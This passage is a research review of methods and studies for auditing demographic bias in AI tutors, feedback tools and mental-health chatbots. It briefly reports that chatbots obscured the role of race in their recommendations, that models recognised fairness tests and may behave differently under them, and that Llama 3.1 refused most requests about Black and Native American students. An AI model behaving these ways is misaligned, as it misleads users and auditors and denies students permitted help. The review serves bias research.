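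Evidence is mixed on how closely LLM judges match human ratings of mental-health conversations. In *MindEval* (2025), the judge's ratings matched psychologists' ratings about as well as those matched each other. But *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites an earlier study that found very little agreement between LLM judges and people, perhaps because that study used overly broad criteria and a ten-point scale. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated the same 1,000 conversations as the LLM judges, and the researchers treated the experts' ratings as a reference point rather than the truth.

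An audit of bias needs a judge whose errors fall equally on both groups, not only one with high average agreement. A judge that marks down replies written in a pupil's dialect creates a disparity even if the tutor is fair, whereas being too generous to everyone does not. This is a realistic worry because the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested, which also score answers, were less accurate on African American English. Researchers can hide the cue from the judge, although the tutor's reply may reveal it by repeating the pupil's name. They can also test the judge directly. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached invented labels, such as a Black or a White author, to identical answers and checked whether the verdict changed.

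### When a different judge gives a different finding

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, examined how much an audit's findings depend on the models used in it. They invented patients with mental-health disorders, covering 37 disorders in all, varied the patients' gender, race and writing style, and generated questions these patients might ask. Three models produced roughly 29,000 answers in total. Three judges decided whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinic, or to get a test or see a specialist.

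The judges often disagreed. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On tests and specialists, two of the judges, Llama and OLMo, gave the same verdict on 97.6% of answers, but their kappa was 0.000. Both gave "no" verdicts almost every time, so they would have agreed about as often if their few "yes" verdicts had been distributed at random. The average kappa across all comparisons was 0.118, and researchers usually want at least 0.60.

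This disagreement led to contradictory findings. Two of the writing styles imitated someone with an eighth-grade education, one leaving out details and the other including them carefully. OLMo's verdicts on one model's answers suggested that patients who left out details were more often told to visit a clinic, while Qwen's verdicts on the same answers suggested the opposite. Both results were statistically significant, so a researcher with only one of these judges could have published either finding in good faith.

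The evidence on gender and race is weaker. The paper's abstract reports significant differences for certain pairs of answering model and judge, but the detailed results on treatment advice show no significant differences by gender or race.

The models in this study were small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and stronger judges may agree more often. Liu and colleagues also had no clinicians' verdicts to show which judge was right. Even so, statistical significance is little evidence of what another judge would find, although it means that a result would probably recur with more answers scored by the same judge. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used two much stronger judges to score the same outputs from ten models. The judges disagreed in 8 of 40 comparisons about whether a demographic cue raised or lowered the bias score.

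### Simulated students and patients

Because a tutoring session has many turns, auditors usually have another language model, called a simulated user, play the pupil. Zhao and colleagues told theirs to act as a struggling, unmotivated pupil who makes mistakes and asks for the answer. Only the tutor received the demographic cue, so any systematic difference should come from the tutor. This method also avoids exposing real children to biased lessons, but the results apply to one type of pupil, played by one model.

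Simulated pupils often behave differently from real ones. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict each pupil's messages in maths chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils. GPT-4.1, with simple instructions to act like a student, chose the same type of move as the real pupil, such as offering an answer, about 50% of the time. The best model that the researchers trained on real chats did so 68% of the time. When the pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake only 2.2% of the time, and no method exceeded about 8%.

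This is a strict test, since the same child might have said something else on another day. But much of what auditors score is how a tutor responds to mistakes, and a tutor may respond differently to the mistakes real children make. Simulated patients have similar problems. In *MindEval*, for example, they wrote almost ten times as much as people did unless the researchers gave them instructions about format.

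Long conversations also add noise. A slight difference in the tutor's opening changes the pupil's reply, which changes what the tutor says next. By the tenth turn, two conversations that began with the same question may have little in common, even if the cue had no effect on the tutor. Zhao and colleagues ran one conversation for each combination of tutor, question and group, so they relied on having many questions to average out these chance differences.

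### From scores to a measure of bias

Weissburg and colleagues use two summary measures, mean absolute bias (MAB) and maximum difference bias (MDB). Both start by standardising the scores within a set of related groups, such as income levels:

Z = (F − μ) / σ

F is one group's average score, such as the average grade level of the explanations it receives. These averages have mean μ and standard deviation σ across the set. MAB is the average absolute value of Z, and MDB is the highest Z minus the lowest.

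Suppose that explanations for low-, middle- and high-income pupils have average grades of 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0. The mean of these grades (μ) is 8.5 and their standard deviation (σ) is 0.41, so the Z scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. MAB, the average of the Z scores' absolute values, is 0.82. MDB, the difference between the highest and lowest Z scores, is 2.45.

Because this formula divides by σ, it removes the size of the gap between the averages. Averages of 8.49, 8.50 and 8.51 give the same MAB and MDB as evenly spaced averages much further apart, and any three averages that are not all equal give an MAB between 0.82 and 0.94. In the printed formula, σ is the spread of the group averages. The researchers may have used the spread of individual results instead, which would avoid this problem. In either case, a reader needs the actual grade levels to judge whether a difference would matter to a pupil.

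Zhao and colleagues use the rank-biserial correlation, which works on pairs. For each question, they subtract one group's score from the other's. They rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and add up the ranks separately for positive differences (W+) and negative ones (W−). Then

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

The table shows an invented example with six questions. Each score is the percentage of the tutor's turns that guided the pupil towards the next step.

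| Question | Emily | Carlos | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 65 | +5 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 2 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 | +15 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | +20 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 75 | −25 | 5 |
| 6 | 90 | 60 | +30 | 6 |

W+ is 1 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 14 and W− is 2 + 5 = 7, so r = (14 − 7)/21 = 0.33. r would be 1 if Emily scored higher every time and −1 if Carlos did. Like MAB, r does not depend on the scale of the differences, so it would still be 0.33 if every difference were a hundredth as large.

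### Why chance alone can look like bias

An r of 0.33 is unremarkable with only six questions, though it looks substantial. If a tutor has no bias, each difference is as likely to favour Carlos as Emily, so r would average zero over many audits. Its standard deviation would be about 1.15/√n, where n is the number of untied pairs.

The trouble starts when researchers take the absolute value |r| to summarise bias in either direction. Positive and negative results then no longer cancel. On a bell-shaped curve, the average distance from zero is about 0.80 standard deviations, so without any bias

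expected |r| ≈ 0.80 × 1.15/√n ≈ 0.92/√n

| Pairs without a tie | Average absolute r from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.13 |
| 85 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.04 |

For six pairs, the exact average difference an unbiased tutor would produce is 0.37, slightly larger than the difference between Emily and Carlos in the example.

If there is no bias, averaging |r| over more measures or groups brings the result closer to 0.92/√n, where n is the number of untied pairs, rather than to zero. This matters for *EduFair-Bench*, which reports many results as averages of |r|, treats 0.10 as the smallest meaningful effect and accepts comparisons with as few as 15 pairs. Most of its comparisons started with hundreds of questions, and chance would contribute much less at that size. But n may be far smaller, because tied pairs are excluded and some measures apply only when the pupil has made a mistake.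 Averages only slightly above 0.10 are therefore weak evidence of bias unless n is large.

### Confidence intervals and placebos

One remedy is to keep the sign of r and calculate a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. Zhao and colleagues do this for individual comparisons with the bootstrap. A program draws pairs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It then calculates r again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance is a less likely explanation. An interval around an average of |r| would not help, because absolute values cannot fall below zero.

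When an audit makes many comparisons, some confidence intervals will exclude zero by chance. In 100 comparisons with no real difference in treatment, about five of the 95% intervals would exclude zero. Researchers therefore require stronger evidence for each comparison when they make many.

The other remedy is a placebo comparison, which repeats the audit with a change that should not matter. An auditor might compare Emily with Anna, another name that suggests a White girl. If the average |r| is 0.15 for Emily and Carlos and 0.13 for Emily and Anna, ethnicity accounts for little of the 0.15.

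In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. As a placebo, they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, and the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% is not clear evidence of gender bias.

The researchers then re-examined an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. They compared each change with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the words, because longer edits change the model's answer more often. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the paraphrase's. All five involved exclamations and other colourful language, and none involved gender. Repeating the original prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of change, question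 and model, the effect exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

A test this strict might miss real bias, so Yang and colleagues also tried it on a task where they expected to find some. They had models classify people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Changing the person's gender to female made "professor" less likely, and the effect was far too consistent to be chance. Yet for the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The models usually gave one profession such a high probability that a small shift rarely changed the answer. Auditors who look only at final answers could miss such a bias, although it might matter when the probabilities are closer.

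Paraphrases are an imperfect placebo because rewording a patient's complaint can change its emphasis and make the comparison too strict. Single-word placebos partly avoid this problem. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* describes a test in which researchers inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in a prompt. When models had to select an answer, the average score rose by 0.102 with "Black" and by 0.025 with "White" but fell by 0.008 with "standing", so sensitivity to an extra word does not explain the increases on that task.

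### What an audit can and cannot show

If a difference remains after these checks, the cue caused it. Comparing real users' chat histories would give less direct evidence, because users differ in what they ask as well as in who they are. The audit shows the effect of a particular name, label or way of writing, but it cannot show where in its training the model learned to respond to it.

A study that finds no difference may have missed one. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on pain treatment for patients of four races and both sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction for the number of tests. They could also rule out any difference of more than one point on a ten-point scale in ratings of pain severity. But their smaller study could have missed a gap of about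 20 percentage points in how often patients received opioids.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked the sensitivity of their audit by planting biases of known size in the data. They measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a planted bias of 0.10 from zero. None of their 36 main comparisons of job applicants, borrowers and patients was significant after correction either. These two audits are good evidence against large, general biases in simple ratings and decisions by recent models. They are less informative about tutoring or emotional support, where bias could appear in tone, in what the model leaves out or over a long conversation.

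Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names and asked for a ranking, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Detecting a test may not explain the ties, because the models also produced ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But an audit like this cannot show how the models would rank realistic applications. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models spontaneously described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time. In those rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any effect of race the researchers measured.

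An audit also depends on a judgement about what the replies should have been. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose correct answer does not depend on the user's race or gender, so they could count any gap between groups as bias. It is harder to judge whether a tutor should use simpler English with a pupil who is still learning the language, and more careful measurement will not settle that.

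## When adapting to a person becomes stereotyping

Good teachers explain the same thing differently to different pupils, and good therapists adjust to each client. An AI tutor that answers two groups differently may be doing the same, so an auditor who finds a disparity still has to decide whether it is a bias. People who disagree about that often apply different standards of fairness.

### Three standards of fairness

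The same-answer standard, which most counterfactual audits apply, requires the answer to stay the same when only the user's group changes. The equal-quality standard allows answers to differ as long as they are equally good for every group. The matching-need standard requires answers to differ as much as needs do. If 30% of one group and 10% of another need some kind of help, then 30% of the first group and 10% of the second should get it.

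The standards conflict when a system knows a user's group but little else. Suppose a maths tutor can add a glossary of terms such as "denominator" to its explanations, and that 30% of pupils still learning English need the glossary, compared with 10% of other pupils. Suppose also that the tutor knows only which pupils are still learning English. An answer is right if it includes the glossary for a pupil who needs it or omits it for one who doesn't.

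| What the tutor does | Right for English learners | Right for other pupils | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nobody a glossary | 70% | 90% | Same answer |
| Gives it to a random 25% of other pupils and no English learners | 70% | 70% | Equal quality |
| Gives it to a random 30% of English learners and 10% of others | 58% | 82% | Matching need |
| Asks all pupils whether they need it | 100% | 100% | All three |

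If nobody gets a glossary, the tutor treats everyone alike but fails a larger share of the English learners. It can close that gap only by giving other pupils glossaries that most of them don't need, which helps no English learner. Giving each group glossaries at the rate it needs them is worse for both groups than giving none, because the glossaries go to pupils at random within each group. Among English learners, the tutor would be right for 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, compared with 70% if nobody got one. Asking pupils whether they need a glossary removes the conflict, provided that they know, because the English-learner label then doesn't affect who gets one.

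Chatbots often adapt to users without asking them. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users revealed their race deliberately or by accident. When users asked about this, the chatbots' replies obscured the influence of race on the recommendations.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that voice assistants, which can often tell a speaker's age and gender from the voice, should adapt to these traits only if the speaker asks them to. Without a rule like this, the same behaviour can count as good personalisation on one test and as stereotyping on another.

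Even with the rule, Ambilduke and colleagues had trouble finding clear examples of good adaptation. For gender, they used health questions whose answers depend on biological sex, and choices between otherwise identical products for men and women, such as razors. They included no adaptations for elderly people, because any they chose might rest on a stereotype about what old people can do. The rule also depends on users asking, and some won't know there is a relevant difference to ask about.

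### The argument from group averages

There is a serious argument for using group membership without being asked:

1. Groups differ, on average, in what they need.
2. The system lacks the facts about this particular user.
3. An adviser who lacks individual facts should go by the average.

It follows that the user's group should influence the advice.

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) quotes Richard Arneson and Frederick Schauer, who both doubt that relying on sound generalisations is wrong in itself. Beeghly gives the example of a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who expects a stranger in uniform to help her. The child is judging someone by apparent group membership, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

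Groups do sometimes differ. English learners, on average, know less English than their classmates. But what a language model learns about a group comes largely from text, which can be wrong. For instance, OLMo's training text understated women's share of many jobs.

The system often does have facts about the individual. A pupil who asks for comments on an essay, for example, has supplied several paragraphs of evidence about how well she writes. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose account Beeghly discusses, holds that we treat people as individuals if we use all the relevant information reasonably available. This test is demanding for a chatbot because it can usually get more information by asking a question.

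Whether someone has access to better information can't be the whole test, though. Beeghly imagines a man from a closed sect who passes a group of gay protesters on a bus and thinks of them as degenerates. Because of his upbringing, he has no access to better information, so he passes the test, but his stereotyping is still wrong. A model trained only on prejudiced text would pass for the same reason.

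A group's average is usually a poor guide to an individual. If two groups' marks follow bell curves of the same width and their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a random pupil from the higher-scoring group will beat a random pupil from the other group only 58% of the time.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a demographic profile helps a language model predict what someone thinks. They took 1,000 people's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and had seven models answer the same questions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was given no information about the person, the average correlation between its answers and the person's own was 0.584. A profile with details such as age, education and occupation raised this only to 0.613, and profiles made the predictions of two other models worse.

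The profile also moved GPT-5.1's answers towards those typical of the person's group. For 80.8% of people, the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. The figure was about 50% when Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another random member of the group. Some of this shift is unavoidable, since the safest guess about a stranger is near the average. But when advice is based on such guesses, the user gets advice for a typical member of the group.

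Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation reduced the figure from 80.8% to 32.4%, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversation preserves more of a person's individuality. However, the correlation also fell, to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investments, so GPT-5.1's answers had moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's.

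The argument also depends on advice having no effect on the differences between groups. Suppose half of all women and half of all men want flexible hours. A career coach recommends them to 60% of women and 40% of men, and one client in five does whatever the coach suggests. Now 52% of women and 48% of men will ask for flexible hours, and anyone who later studies these requests will find a difference that the coach created. Born and colleagues similarly worry that AI advice could steer women and men into traditional roles, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

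### What a system misses by ignoring groups

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system can also fail people by ignoring group membership altogether. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A chatbot that treated the two alike would give a Muslim job applicant bad advice.

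Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognise differences between groups that matter. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions in each set call for a distinction between two groups, and half call for equal treatment. There are two scores:

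difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

If a model gets 600 of the 1,000 distinctions in a set right, and also draws a distinction in 200 of the 1,000 cases that call for equal treatment, its two scores are 0.6 (600 of 1,000) and 0.75 (600 of 800). Random guessing would score a third on both.

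Two models that scored at least 0.95 on popular older tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on these newer tests. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions could raise difference awareness, but contextual awareness then fell.

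Some of the "correct" answers depend on values. One set of questions assumes that employers and others should do more to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, which many people would dispute. Wang and colleagues therefore keep such questions separate from factual ones. The questions are also mostly about groups in general, not about the person using the chatbot. A chatbot can give correct advice about hijabs without guessing a user's religion from her name, so the case for difference awareness gives only limited support to the argument from averages.

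*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can recognise relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is easier. The researchers had ten models first decide whether a group difference mattered, and then answer the question. This method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

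However, the models' first decisions, about whether a question called for a distinction, were poor. Half of the questions in each set did, but Llama 3 decided that at least 98.9% did in every set. For GPT-5.6-Luna, a much newer model, the figure ranged from 10.6% to 96.7%, depending on the set. The higher scores may therefore come partly from models drawing distinctions more often, whether or not the questions called for them.

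The scores also depend heavily on how the prompt is formatted. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran questions from the same test on 13 models in 22 prompt formats, changing details such as whether the options had letters or bullet points. For a typical model and question set, the format accounted for about 90% of the variation in difference awareness. Examples like the hijab are better evidence than any model's score that group differences can matter.

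### ADHD and the choice of reference

An auditor has to know the real differences to apply the matching-need standard. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, tried this for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sentences describing symptoms and had it match each one with "women", "men" or "basketball", which was included to check that the model was answering sensibly. In a second test, they replaced "women" and "men" with names such as Kristin and Shawn.

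Many tests of this kind treat a 50/50 gender split as unbiased. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan instead compared the results with the share of women among 2,110 adults with ADHD at Dutch clinics.

| Type of ADHD | Women among clinic patients | Female answers, explicit words | Female answers, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 59.2% | 80.4% | 38.5% |
| Combined | 61.3% | 93.1% | 60.7% |

For the hyperactive-impulsive type, the explicit words gave 72.3% female answers, close to the clinics' 72.7%, but only 44 patients had this type.

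Whether the answers seem biased can depend on what they are compared with. For the combined type, the answers with names look biased towards women if the ideal is an even split, but they match the clinic figures almost exactly. The clinic figures are also open to dispute. Studies have typically found 1.6 to 2 men with ADHD for every woman, which would make women 33% to 38% of the total, so 60.7% would be far too high. These older figures may be biased too, because clinicians have often missed ADHD in women.

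Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the explicit words may have triggered overcorrection. Word order could also explain part of the result. The prompts always put "women" before "men" but the male name before the female one, so GPT-4o may have favoured whichever came first. The study tested only GPT-4o, an older model, and its forced choices are very different from a conversation with someone who wonders whether she has ADHD. Even a perfect match with the true proportions would tell her little about herself, because the totals can be right when many of the individual answers are wrong, as with the randomly distributed glossaries.

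### Hard cases

A woman asks a chatbot how to negotiate a job offer and doesn't mention her hours. Even if women want flexible hours more often than men do, a chatbot that lists flexible hours as her top priority may give too little weight to something she wants more, such as a higher salary.

Eidelson (2013) argues in *Treating People as Individuals* that we can generalise about people and still respect their individuality. As Beeghly describes the account, respecting individuality means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how people have chosen to shape their lives, and not belittling their capacity to choose. The chatbot could mention flexible hours to everyone, or ask the woman what matters most to her. If she says she collects her children at three, it becomes sensible to recommend flexible hours, as it would be for a father who said the same.

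Identical treatment works less well for clients from cultures where people describe depression through bodily symptoms. *Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes Miss Lin, a Chinese graduate student in the United States who had palpitations, dizziness, fatigue and headaches. A psychiatrist diagnosed mixed depression and anxiety. Treatment helped, but she ended it. A cousin was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and her family felt so stigmatized by it that she could not accept the term "depressive disorder". She explained that in China her illness would be called neurasthenia or a stress-related condition, and her clinicians got back in touch with her using that label.

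In another of their cases, a Mexican man in California kept missing medical appointments for his HIV-positive son, and clinicians assumed his cultural beliefs about illness were the reason. In fact, he understood HIV and its treatment very well, but he was a poorly paid bus driver who often worked late shifts and had no time to go.

Kleinman and Benson recommend asking each patient, "What do you call this problem?", rather than asking what Mexicans or Chinese people call it. The two cases they chose can't show how often this works, and they acknowledge that there is little good evidence that attention to culture improves care. Still, their approach sensibly uses knowledge about groups to suggest questions. A chatbot could ask anyone with unexplained fatigue and headaches about their mood, then use the person's own word for the problem.

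An accurate label can still lead a model to respond wrongly. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had models comment on 600 middle-school essays and varied the description of the writer in the instructions. One description said the student was designated an English language learner, and another said the student was Hispanic or Latino. The language learner label describes a learning need and could justify plainer wording in the comments, but it could not justify going easy on a weak argument, because pupils can reason well in a language they are still learning. "Hispanic" justifies neither change, since many Hispanic pupils grow up speaking English, and the essay is better evidence of a pupil's English than either label. Yet the study found that when the instructions mentioned a pupil's race or language status, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism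 of the same essay.

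## Explanations and writing feedback for students

Researchers have long documented that teachers who expect little of a pupil may set easier work, praise average work warmly and leave serious faults unmentioned. The pupil may never notice, because each lesson or comment seems kind and reasonable by itself. A language model could learn the same habits from text about schools.

### The same essays with different labels

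Tan and colleagues looked for this habit in comments on essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. Half of the essays were letters to a school principal about compulsory community service. In the other half, students argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural, not made by aliens. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3 each commented on every essay.

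The researchers instructed the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on particular passages in the way that best met the student's needs. They then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." They compared the comments for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with those for White students, and made the same comparison between female and male students, low and high achievers, and unmotivated and motivated students. For English learners and students with a learning disability, they compared the comments with ones written without any label.

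Next, they looked for words that became more common under one label. Suppose "powerful" appears 90 times in 100,000 words of comments to Black students and 40 times in 100,000 words of comments to White students. The word is 2.25 times as common in the first set, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.81. The uncertainty in this figure depends mainly on the two counts:

√(1/90 + 1/40) = 0.19

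Dividing 0.81 by 0.19 gives a z-score of 4.3, well above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The full method also adds a number to each count, based on how common the word is in both sets combined, so that a rare word cannot get an extreme score from a few appearances. Tan and colleagues removed words about the essay topics, kept words that were significant for more than one model, and listed the 20 highest-scoring words for each label, some of which are shown in the table.

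| Label | Words that became more common | Words that became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague, unclear |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, explain, claim, data |
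| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Learning disability | great, easier, shorter, simpler | reasoning, analysis, support, vague |
| Low achievement | spelling, error, unclear, proofread | nuanced, compelling, exploring, strengthen |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | structure, academic, nuanced, grammatical |

Lowered expectations seem to take two forms here. Students labelled Black, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got warmer comments, and for most of these groups the comments contained fewer of the words teachers use to ask for a better argument. Students labelled English learners or low achievers got little extra warmth, and their comments focused on spelling and grammar. Comments to students labelled Hispanic shifted in much the same direction as those to English learners.

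*AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026), an article in the American newspaper *Education Week*, quotes two comments side by side. A student labelled female was told, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" A student labelled male was told, "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." The first comment came from the smaller Llama model and the second from GPT-4o, so part of the difference may be due to the models. The word counts are better evidence because they cover the same essays under both labels.

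The word counts are less convincing as evidence that models withheld criticism. They measure each word's share of the comments' total words. If a model adds a compliment to every comment and cuts nothing, the word "evidence" makes up a smaller share, although the student gets as much advice about evidence as before. Tan and colleagues conclude that several groups received less constructive criticism, and the comments they quote fit that conclusion. But they based it on the word lists and on reading examples, without counting the criticisms or having teachers rate the comments blind.

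### How large the changes were

To measure each shift, Tan and colleagues calculated what percentage of the words in the comments came from a label's list of 20. They left out very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label | Listed words without any label | Increase with the label | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 points | 180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 points | 118% |
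| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 points | 59% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 points | 102% |
| English learner | 4.9% | 3.8 points | 78% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 points | 74% |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 points | 9% |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 2.4 points | 22% |

The 180% rise for the Black label started from a very low base, so it amounts to only about two extra words in every hundred. The English-learner label changed twice as many words, although its relative increase was less than half as large. The student's sex made little difference by either measure.

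Some of the effect of the Black label came simply from mentioning race. When the instructions described the student as White, words from the Black list still rose by 34%. Subtracting that rise as a rough placebo leaves an increase of about 1.5 points.

A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the words and measured the increase using the same comments. They picked the 20 words that had risen most, so the total was bound to rise. If the label had no effect but 20 words were each two standard errors above zero by chance, their total would be about nine standard errors above zero (2 × √20), which would look like overwhelming evidence. The gap between the female and male labels is only about ten standard errors, so the way the words were selected could account for much of it. The gaps for Black versus White students and for English learners versus no label are each above 25 standard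 errors, which is much harder to explain this way. Chance is also unlikely to produce 20 words that are significant in more than one model. A cleaner test would choose the words using comments on half of the essays and count them in comments on the other half.

The two essay topics allow a partial check of this. When Tan and colleagues made separate lists for community service and for Mars, 63% to 72% of the top words matched for labels about achievement, learning needs and motivation, but only 24% to 38% matched for race and sex. The researchers say many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, but the exact percentages for race and sex probably depend heavily on the essay's topic. A model has far more opportunity to mention leadership or family when responding to a letter about helping one's community than to an essay about a rock formation.

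Labels this blunt may also be rare in practice, although school software often holds such information and could pass it on. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. Feedback for students with Black names contained somewhat more of the words on the Black list, and feedback for those with names that were not White or not male contained slightly more of the words associated with learning disability and low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the labels, which fits Tonneau and colleagues' finding that models often fail to infer race from a name. If a writing tool has only a student's name, such as Carlos, the effect on its comments is probably slight.

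### Easier explanations

A request to explain a topic may contain no evidence of the student's ability, so it leaves more room for guessing than an essay submitted for feedback. Weissburg and colleagues gave models one label at a time, from a set of 27 covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income, and no other information about the student.

In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations of the same topic at three or five levels of difficulty. The researchers collected more than 17,000 of these explanations, mostly news stories that a website for English learners had published at three levels. In the other task, the model wrote its own explanations of 207 topics, and the researchers estimated their reading level with readability formulas. The researchers tested nine models, but they ran every task on only three of them: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and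 the largest Llama 3.1.

Averaged over the tasks, income had the largest effect on difficulty by mean absolute bias, and income and disability had the largest effects by maximum difference bias. Sex and race had the smallest effects on both measures. Neither measure gives the gap in grade levels. The direction of the effects also varied. In the next table, "stereotype" means a group that people often assume is less able got easier material, and "reversed" means it got harder material.

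| Task and model | Disability | Income | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, GPT-4o | Stereotype | Stereotype | Mixed | Mixed |
| Writing, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Stereotype | Stereotype | Stereotype | Reversed |
| Writing, Llama 3.1 | Stereotype | Stereotype | Mixed | Reversed |
| Choosing, GPT-4o | Reversed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Choosing, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
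| Choosing, Llama 3.1 | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |

GPT-4o therefore wrote simpler explanations for disabled students but chose harder ones for them. Weissburg and colleagues consider both directions harmful, since students learn best from material at the right level. But the choosing task may be unreliable. The researchers included the labels "beginner", "average" and "expert" as a check, and many models chose unexpectedly easy texts for experts and for high-income students. When the researchers asked GPT-4o why, its response described advanced students as best suited to "high-level" explanations. The model may have treated the simplest text as a high-level overview.

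A model that treated privileged students as advanced could choose easier texts for them, which would look like a reversed stereotype. Weissburg and colleagues consider experts and high-income students special cases, because they were the only groups with low scores that GPT-4o described as advanced. The writing task still seems more trustworthy, because the grade level of its explanations rose as expected from beginners to average students to experts, and from children (about grade 7) to teenagers (about grade 10) to college students (about grade 13).

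The written explanations also differed in ways that a readability formula cannot detect. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student with an example about swapping apples for oranges with a friend, while its explanation for a high-income student suggested that the student might be involved in international business. It explained plumbing to a Christian student as a way to look after God's gift of water. When the label was "Hispanic", all the models often answered in Spanish, although the instructions were in English and they answered every other group in English. Those answers would not help a student who speaks no Spanish.

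Llama 3.1 treated some groups unequally by refusing to answer. In the choosing task, it refused more than 90% of requests about Black and Native American students, and fewer than 20% for any other group. Training against racial stereotypes is a plausible cause, though nobody tested this. Weissburg and colleagues excluded refusals from their scores, so the low scores for race omit the cases in which a Black student would have received nothing.

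### Students in India and the United States

Students belong to several groups at once, and the categories that matter differ between countries. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adapted Weissburg and colleagues' two tasks to science and mathematics teaching in India and the United States, using 100 invented students for each country. The Indian profiles gave each student's caste category, income, gender, disability, home area, school board, type of college and language of instruction. The American profiles gave race instead of caste, and type of school instead of school board and language of instruction.

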